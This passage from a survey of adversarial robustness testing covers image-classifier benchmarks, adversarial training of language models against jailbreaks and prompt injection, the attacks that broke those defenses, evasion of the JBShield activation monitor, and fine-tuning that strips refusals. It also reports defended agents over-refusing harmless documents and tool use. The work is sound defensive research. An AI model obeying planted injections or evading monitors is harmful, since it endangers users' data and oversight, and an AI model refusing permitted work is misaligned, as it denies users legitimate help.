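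The results also show why the package needs different kinds of attack. The developers of one CIFAR-10 model had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB failed on every image, while the two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. When a gradient-free attack works better than gradient-based ones, it is a typical sign of gradient masking. The four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%, because another attack succeeded on some of the images that Square Attack had not broken.

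The most robust models in the study all used a variation of adversarial training. Several defenses reported to beat the original 2017 method turned out to be considerably weaker. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as a replacement for attacks designed for each one.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models on a common scale. To make a standard test meaningful, it accepts only models that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimization on each input. Defenses that break these rules often only make gradients harder to follow, though randomized smoothing is an exception because it comes with a proof of robustness. RobustBench also invites people to submit stronger attacks on listed models, and it aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

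The table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets measured on a scale of 0 to 255. ImageNet is a much harder set of photos with 1,000 possible labels. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r = 8 | Top-ranked (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
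| CIFAR-10, r = 8 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, r = 4 | Top-ranked (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, r = 4 | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet, r = 4 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Robustness has improved substantially since 2017, but an attacker can still make the best model misclassify more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it normally gets right, with changes of about 3% of the pixel range. The leaderboard has also slowed down. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024.

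Small differences in rank mean little. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, or six images out of 5,000. The choice of attack matters more. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, uses MeanSparse, a technique for modifying a network after training. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, presumably because somebody found a stronger attack. On ImageNet, MeanSparse falls from 62.12% to 58.92%, slightly below the unmodified network's 59.56%.

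### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects against the kinds of changes used in training, and testers should expect less protection against other changes. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model with a budget of r = 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1. Its accuracy was at least as high at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3. Accuracy at the training budget alone would not show this drop, which is one reason to plot accuracy over a range of budgets.

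The effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of change to an image as well as its size. Croce and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 photos with heavy artificial fog, which changes many pixels by far more than 8. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is not an attack, and adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption. But a developer of a road-sign classifier could be badly wrong to assume that a robust model would also cope better with bad weather.

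Attackers can choose whichever kind of image change works best. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds, including ℓ∞, ℓ2 and spatial changes such as moving or rotating the image. Worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower than the average. Talluri also describes earlier work with 16 models and nine types of attack, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. The paper overstates how often Croce and Hein found reductions of more than 10 points, so its figures warrant some caution. Still, the worst case can never be better than the average, and a system open to several kinds of attack needs a test that counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

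### The cost in clean accuracy and computing

Developers usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which makes it hard to see how much accuracy on clean images is lost in exchange for robustness. In RobustBench's ImageNet table, the top model beats the ordinary one even on clean images, but the ordinary model is a much older and smaller network, so the comparison doesn't show that robustness leaves clean accuracy intact.

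Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. Comparing the same network architecture with and without adversarial training best isolates the effect of the training. Where published results allowed an exact match, the robust models under the ℓ∞ budgets had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 labels) and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old models. They may understate the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, because the ordinary models used their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones.

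For a developer who can use any architecture, the relevant comparison is with the best ordinary models, which in Bunzel's data reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the top robust model makes about 12 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary one.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. If the 91.0% model failed on every attacked image and all mistakes were equally harmful, the top robust model on ImageNet would make fewer mistakes only when attackers supplied more than about 17% of the inputs. A mistake that an attacker chooses is often much worse than a random one, which lowers this threshold. Adversarial training might be worthwhile for a phishing filter, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

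Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent or better methods could remove it, but it has become smaller. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly listed robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91.0%. MixedNUTS recovers some accuracy by also using an ordinary classifier, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4 points lower than the top-ranked model's.

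Training on seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD step takes about as much work as an ordinary training step. Developers often reduce the computation on large datasets. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used three-step PGD, which lowers the factor to about four. Robust models also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image, although it could learn the task from clean images. Adversarial training can also weaken privacy by making membership inference easier.

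Testing also takes a lot of computation. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on each image that survives all its attacks, so researchers often report ImageNet results on a sample of 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

### Errors in the attacks themselves

Even a well-known attack can produce wrong results if its implementation is faulty. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave every attack the same number of queries and plotted the network's remaining accuracy at each perturbation budget. They combined the best results from all the attacks into a single curve and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. A score of 100% meant that the attack matched the best known result at every budget.

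On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Other implementations crashed under certain conditions, and many libraries return the last altered image instead of the best one found. APGD makes up half of AutoAttack, so a tester who picked the weaker version could greatly overestimate a model's robustness, even though the report would name a respected attack. Testers can guard against this by first running the attack on a public model with a known robust accuracy and checking that the result matches.

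Watching the attack's progress is a less reliable check. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had clearly different robust accuracies, but their average loss rose similarly and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished the networks better. The study covers only one small architecture and a simple dataset, but it gives testers a reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as evidence of robustness.

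A correct implementation of AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses. Talluri describes a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, has separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness. Talluri also reports that it can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of the two terms. A developer who changes these settings therefore has to retest the model, even if an earlier version resisted attack.

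## Adversarial training in language models

Developers have adopted adversarial training to make language models more resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The method used for images does not carry over directly, for three reasons.

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change tokens slightly, as PGD does with pixels, and has to search among whole replacements. A standard white-box method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps the suffix's tokens for ones that make a compliant answer more likely. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute of GPU time per example and that adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example.

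Language models have no agreed perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Tiny changes to the pixels in a photo of a stop sign don't change what it shows. But an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt and keep its purpose, while adding the word "not" can reverse that purpose. Developers therefore can't specify the full set of inputs that the model should withstand.

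Whether an attack on a language model has succeeded depends on what the answer means, but SEP, a benchmark of instructions planted in data, counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate". They instead required nine calls to three judge models to agree, and the resulting labels matched their own every time.

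### What each method optimizes

R2D2, from 2024, is the method closest to adversarial training for image models. During training, it runs GCG against the current model and trains the model to refuse the prompts GCG finds. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with an ordinary model of the same size. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 88.7% against the ordinary model. But PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose, still succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 69.5% against the ordinary model.

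Other methods avoid the token search by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then computes further numbers, called activations. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training perturbs the activations. The latent version, as He, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, looks for

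min over θ of E [ L(θ; x, y) + λ · max over ‖H′ − H‖ ≤ r of L(θ; H′, y) ]

where H stands for one layer's activations on the input x, H′ for an altered version of them, and λ for the weight given to attacks. This brings back a budget and lets developers use PGD, although an eight-step attack still takes up about two thirds of the computation. The difficulty is that a distance between activations has no clear meaning in words. Some evidence suggests that robustness to altered embeddings carries over to text attacks, but Chen and colleagues tried this kind of training against prompt injection and did not find it effective.

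Circuit Breakers targets the harmful answer instead of the attack. Zou and colleagues presented it as an alternative to adversarial training, because they expected a harmful answer to need similar activations whichever attack drew it out. On harmful text, training minimizes

max(0, cos(A_new, A_old))

where A_old and A_new are the activations of the original model and the one in training. This pushes the new activations to be at right angles to the old ones, so that the model can't continue the harmful answer. On harmless conversations, training keeps the two sets of activations close together. For Llama-3-8B, average compliance with harmful requests across ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

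StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection by separating instructions from data. The application puts the user's request in one type of message and untrusted text, such as an email, in another. Training then teaches the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text. StruQ trains on correct answers alone, while the two SecAlign methods use pairs of answers. To make a pair, Meta SecAlign's developers use a fixed template to plant a second task in the data. The preferred answer, y_w, does the user's task, and the rejected answer, y_l, does the planted one. Training minimizes

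−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the original. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on preferences.

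### Attacks on the trained defenses

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* raised this to 96% with a search attack. The paper's trained attacker model reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Many of the successful attack texts imitated messages from the system.

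Other attacks have since been as successful. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker model on only 100 examples, and across the paper's benchmarks the attacker broke Meta-SecAlign-8B nearly 100% of the time within ten tries. In the same tests, search attacks succeeded 11% to 21% of the time on a single try. But when Chen and colleagues gave one of these search methods, TAP, up to 800 tries per case against an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Meta SecAlign's method, it succeeded in 84.6% of cases.

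Training can also miss an entire type of attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that take effect only when a later message from the user triggers them. In 2,002 test episodes, immediate injections never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, but delayed ones did in 11.8%. The model's training had covered only single turns, whereas by the time a delayed injection took effect, the planted instruction was part of the conversation history and the newest message came from the user.

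In the original tests of Circuit Breakers, Zou and colleagues reported ASRs of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models for attacks that could change the embeddings without limit. An attacker with that much freedom should nearly always succeed, as with unlimited changes to an image, so the low ASRs were a warning sign that the attacks were weak. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the ASRs to 57.2% and 51.7% by using only the signs of the gradient and starting from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. When they also generated 20 answers over the course of each attack, the ASR rose to 100% on both models. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the result matters mainly for open models. The 100% ASR in *The Attacker Moves Second* is more worrying for closed models, because that attacker only wrote text.

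JBShield also relies on activations, but it monitors them without retraining the model. It computes one score for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers had reported an ASR of 0% even for attacks modified to avoid it. But an attacker needs to lower only one score, which Derya and Sunar (2026) exploited in *Revisiting JBShield*. Their best attack, which lowered the toxicity score and suppressed the model's tendency to refuse, had an ASR of 53.4%.

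That percentage covers only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100. A simpler attack that lowered only the toxicity score also succeeded on 47, which suggests that the two-score rule was the main weakness. JBShield can also adjust the activations to restore refusals, and the ASR against this version was up to 30.7%. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that checks several layers at once and takes 13 times as much computation. They measured an ASR of only 7% against it, but outsiders would need to attack it too before that figure could be strong evidence.

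### Adversarial training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. The team wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email, then ran automated attacks to find triggers. Triggers are texts that make the model send private data to an attacker. The team used the best ones to generate thousands more. For each successful trigger, it obtained a safe answer by adding a warning to the prompt. It fine-tuned Gemini on the safe answers and also used reinforcement learning.

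The team then ran three attacks afresh against the new model, in an email scenario and a calendar scenario, and measured how often the best single trigger worked in conversations it had not been optimized on. The average ASR was 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0, but the drop varied widely by attack and scenario. Beam Search, which produces random-looking suffixes, fell from 74.8% to 4.2% with email and from 98.6% to 0% with the calendar. TAP, which writes ordinary language, fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with email but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

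Triggers optimized against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team writes that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had relied on this static test. The adaptive results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training either, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Using the same attack algorithms for training and testing also weakens the results.

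Adversarial training combined well with a simple defense, a warning added to the prompt, which reduced TAP's attack success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%.

### Fixed attacks and attacks found during training

*The Attacker Moves Second* explains the failures of trained defenses by analogy with images. Training on a fixed set of weak attacks doesn't generalize, and only training that optimizes attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by making two changes to Meta SecAlign's method.

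The first change replaced the fixed template with a search. For each training example, an attacker model generates eight injections, the current model responds to each, and a judge model scores the responses. The search repeats this 30 times, using the scores to guide the next eight injections, and training uses the best of the 240. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B.

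The second change was to the loss. DPO keeps the model close to the original on inputs that contain an injection, where the original tends to obey the attacker. SecPO replaces π₀(y | x) with π₀(y | x_clean), the original model's probability for the same answer when the injection is absent. This keeps the trained model's behavior on injected inputs close to the original's behavior on clean ones. In practice, it gives more weight to training examples where the injection most changed the original model's preference.

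The table gives the ASR on SEP for two attacks not used in training. The search attack comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, search (800 tries) | Llama-3.1-8B, *PISmith* (10 tries) | Qwen3.6-27B, search (800 tries) | Qwen3.6-27B, *PISmith* (10 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, DPO | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Optimized attacks, DPO | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
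| Optimized attacks, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Stronger training attacks clearly helped, but only the Llama model was trained on attacks optimized against itself. For the larger Qwen model, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found for Llama, and the attack success rate still fell a lot, so a fixed set of attacks can work if they are strong enough. The comparison can't show how much reusing attacks weakens the defense, because the two models also differ in size and family.

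R2D2 trained against attacks optimized with GCG but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which is evidence that optimizing attacks during training isn't enough. The choice of attack also matters, and training on attacks in ordinary language seems to work better against an attacker who writes ordinary language.

The training objective also affects robustness to adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two methods that train on fixed pairs of prompts, each consisting of a clean prompt and a version with an attack. One method trains the model to give the same answer to both. The other trains it so that its activations just before it answers match those for the clean prompt. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, matching answers did better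 on a benchmark of fixed injections, with an attack success rate of 4.4%, compared with 29.6% for matching activations. Against the trained attacker, matching activations did better, with a rate of 37.0%, compared with 57.4% for matching answers. Undefended models failed nearly 100% of the time against the trained attacker.

Neither method held up against prompt injection on Gemma-4-E4B, one of the five models. For jailbreaks, matching activations brought the trained attacker's success rate close to zero on three of the five. These gains came from a fixed training set, so the explanation in *The Attacker Moves Second* seems too strict. Training on weak fixed attacks is a serious handicap, but a better objective can partly make up for it.

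### The best results so far

The best evidence for adversarial training in language models comes from the defended Qwen model. The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries each, compared with 78.8% when the same model used Meta SecAlign's method. The training examples involved no tool use, so the protection carried over to a new kind of task. It also carried over to instructions written on images, where an adaptive attack never succeeded in up to 1,600 tries, compared with 77% to 100% of the time with Meta SecAlign's method.

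The mean cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the median from $2.56 to $13.20. The higher figures are rough because they are based on only seven successes. A cost of $35 will not deter an attacker who stands to gain thousands of dollars, but it could matter to one who has to find a new attack for every target.

Chen and colleagues tested their own defense and used no human attackers, although in *The Attacker Moves Second* people had broken scenarios that the search attack did not. The main tests also assume that the attacker lacks the weights and that the application correctly labels all untrusted text. The injections that still worked tended to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. In one, a project's documentation claimed that the project's tests would pass only if the agent added a file with weak cryptography. On DTaP, a set of realistic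 agent tasks, the model also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Other researchers can check the results with a version of the search attack that Chen and colleagues released, which covers all 80 AgentDojo cases for under $200.

Large developers also train their models against attacks but keep their methods private, so outsiders can only measure the finished models. On DTaP, the defended Qwen model had an ASR of 7.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 8.1% and GPT-5.5 had 20.8%. The models ran in different agent software, so the comparison is loose.

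*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. On two kinds of attack, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Static disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. Because Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Fable 5, developers can't assume that a new version is at least as robust as the last one.

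### The cost to usefulness

Defense training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In Zou and colleagues' tests, R2D2 scored 6.00 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model, though other differences in their training may explain part of the gap.

The losses can be much larger for agents. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended models 97 AgentDojo tasks with no real attacks but some suspicious-sounding phrases added to the tool outputs. They also showed the models 61 harmless technical documents that use words such as "bypass" and "override".

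| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless documents refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

In their first actions, before they had seen any outside text, StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands and SecAlign models often refused to use their tools at all. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to surface patterns instead of recognizing threats.

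Their summary makes the damage look more uniform than it was. It compares defended models, which ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, with undefended models, which did so on 13%, but the 99% is for Mistral and the 13% is for Llama. Undefended Mistral already ran out of steps on about half the tasks. Meta SecAlign, the newest of the three defenses, completed 85.6% of tasks, about one percentage point less than undefended Llama-3-8B, though the comparison is inexact because Meta SecAlign is built on the later Llama-3.1-8B.

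More recent training seems to do little harm to models' abilities. Chen and colleagues' defended Qwen model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, against 89.7% before training. It also matched the original model on AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans in response to what they read. Google DeepMind reports no loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, citing a high score on a public chatbot leaderboard. Such a leaderboard might not reveal the failures that Li and Zhao found in agents.

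Some commercial models may still be too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 scored 70.0% on AgentDyn and GPT-5.5 scored 83.3%, and they attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. Developers have proposed two broad kinds of defense, one that makes harmful fine-tuning ineffective and one that makes it ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Several methods apply the min-max idea to fine-tuning by simulating a short harmful run and adjusting the weights until that run fails.

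A real attacker can train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six such defenses to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates. This made 72 runs, each with three passes through the data. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

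All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, and the average harmfulness score rose by 0.372. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so an increase alone is weaker evidence that a defense failed than a comparison with an undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, so the defenses did not delay the increase much either.

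One combination, the VAA defense on Zephyr-7B, did hold, keeping the harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model started with an accuracy of only 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model, so it had lost much of its usefulness before the attack began. In some other runs, the attack itself reduced accuracy. At the highest learning rate, VAA on Qwen3-8B ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. Testers therefore need to track ability and harmfulness together, because a harmful model that can no longer do much is of limited use to an attacker.

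Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once and used a single set of harmful data, so the exact figures could shift. They also kept the attack simple. A determined attacker could change the data, learning schedule or training objective as well as the duration. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had earlier found that changes as small as a new random seed or a different learning-rate schedule could overturn the original conclusions about two other defenses, RepNoise and TAR.

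## Cleaning images before they reach the model

Some developers clean each image before it reaches the classifier. A cleaning step g processes the image x, and the classifier f labels the result, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). This doesn't require retraining the classifier or choosing in advance which attacks to defend against.

The simplest cleaning steps are fixed transformations that discard fine detail, such as JPEG compression or reducing the bit depth, which leaves fewer brightness levels. Purification redraws the image using a generative model trained on ordinary images. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

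A white-box tester needs the gradient of the loss through both f and g. Many cleaning steps mask this gradient, and computing it through a long purification process can take more memory than a GPU has. Many wrong results in this area come from how testers handled these problems.

### Approximating a missing gradient

Suppose g reduces bit depth by rounding each pixel value down to a multiple of 32. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so do 99 and 101. An attacker with a budget of r = 8 can lower the 100 to 92, which rounds down to 64, so the classifier receives a value 32 lower, four times the attacker's change. PGD misses this attack because tiny changes have no effect, which makes the gradient zero. A tester who runs PGD on the whole system will see accuracy stay high and may wrongly conclude that the cleaning works.

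Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A cleaning step should leave ordinary images almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that g does nothing when computing gradients:

1. Run the current image x′ through the real cleaning step to get g(x′).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x′).
3. Use it as if it were the gradient at x′.
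4. Take a PGD step and repeat.

Step 1 has to use the real cleaning method. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became much weaker or stopped working. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

If g changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker can substitute another smooth function that resembles g. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sharp jumps with ramps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had weakened it.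 There was a warning sign in the developers' own results, where attack images prepared on a different model lowered the combination's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under their white-box attack.

### Averaging over the defense's randomness

Another defense from 2018 resized each image by a random amount and then padded it at random, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. An attacker can use the gradient for one combination to fool the classifier on that combination, but the same change to the image may fail on the next. A tester who uses such gradients will see the attack fail and may conclude that the defense works.

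Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over all the random outcomes. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

so the attacker can draw several transformations at each step, compute the gradient for each, and move in the direction of their average. The developers of the resizing defense had optimized their strongest attack against a small, fixed set of combinations. It left 32.8% accuracy, counting only images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

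### The transformation defenses of 2018

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations for ImageNet photos: cropping and rescaling, reducing bit depth, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, and both together against the other two. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%, and the attackers could make the classifier give any wrong label they chose.

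Two early purifiers did slightly better. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each image toward a more probable one nearby. Its developers thought nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient took too much computation and nearly vanished. BPDA avoided that computation and cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, replaced each image with the closest one its generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator could produce adversarial images, so a perfect version of this defense would leave them unchanged. The actual defense did not always find the closest image, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

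### DiffPure

A stronger generative model might still make purification work. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds a moderate amount of noise to the input:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

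where z is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, in about 100 small steps for CIFAR-10, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys the content of the picture.

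On CIFAR-10 with r = 8, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data. It also seemed to resist unfamiliar attacks, keeping 55.0% accuracy against small spatial distortions, while a model adversarially trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 4.8%.

The AutoAttack result depended on an approximate gradient. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing every intermediate result from the denoising steps, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

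### The dispute over gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate fits in memory, so the attacker can differentiate it directly. Lee and Kim then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. For GDMP, a purifier that also steers the denoising toward the original picture, robust accuracy fell from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

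BPDA worked well against the 2018 defenses, but it assumes that cleaning hardly changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that this roughly holds for JPEG compression and simple blurring but not for diffusion models, which alter the structure of even clean images. BPDA can also hide large differences between defenses. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without steering and with two kinds of steering. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74% and 76%. Under surrogate gradients, they scored 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with the other.

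Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found that diffusion purification made them less robust. One such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Lee and Kim recommended testing purifiers with exact gradients where possible and surrogate gradients otherwise, and using PGD with EOT rather than AutoAttack, under which DiffPure had 63.60% robust accuracy.

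Testers can now get exact gradients by checkpointing, which saves only the image after each denoising step. Working backward, the computer recomputes one step at a time from the saved images and multiplies the gradients together. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant, whereas the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps. They used checkpointing to attack a slightly modified version of an older purifier with 1,500 steps. Accuracy was 6.08%, compared with the 54.90% the purifier's developers had reported under BPDA.

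But checkpointing is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, small rounding differences in the time variable could build up until the recomputed steps no longer matched the originals. Others ignored part of the path from the input to the output. This omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. Standard software drops the gradient through the steering by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to follow. The developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing gradients restored, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy was 25.78% when it took a majority vote over many runs.

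Once testers had good gradients, their results for DiffPure largely agreed. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83%, Du and colleagues found 45.69% with a single run per image, and Kassis and colleagues found 48.05%. All three are close to Lee and Kim's figure, so the surrogate seems to have been a good approximation.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random runs can weaken the attack, and proposed concentrating on the runs that are easiest to fool. But when Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients, it beat the ordinary attack by three images out of 256 on DiffPure under majority voting, and did clearly worse on GDMP. The original improvement probably had more to do with faulty gradients than with averaging.

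### One random run or many

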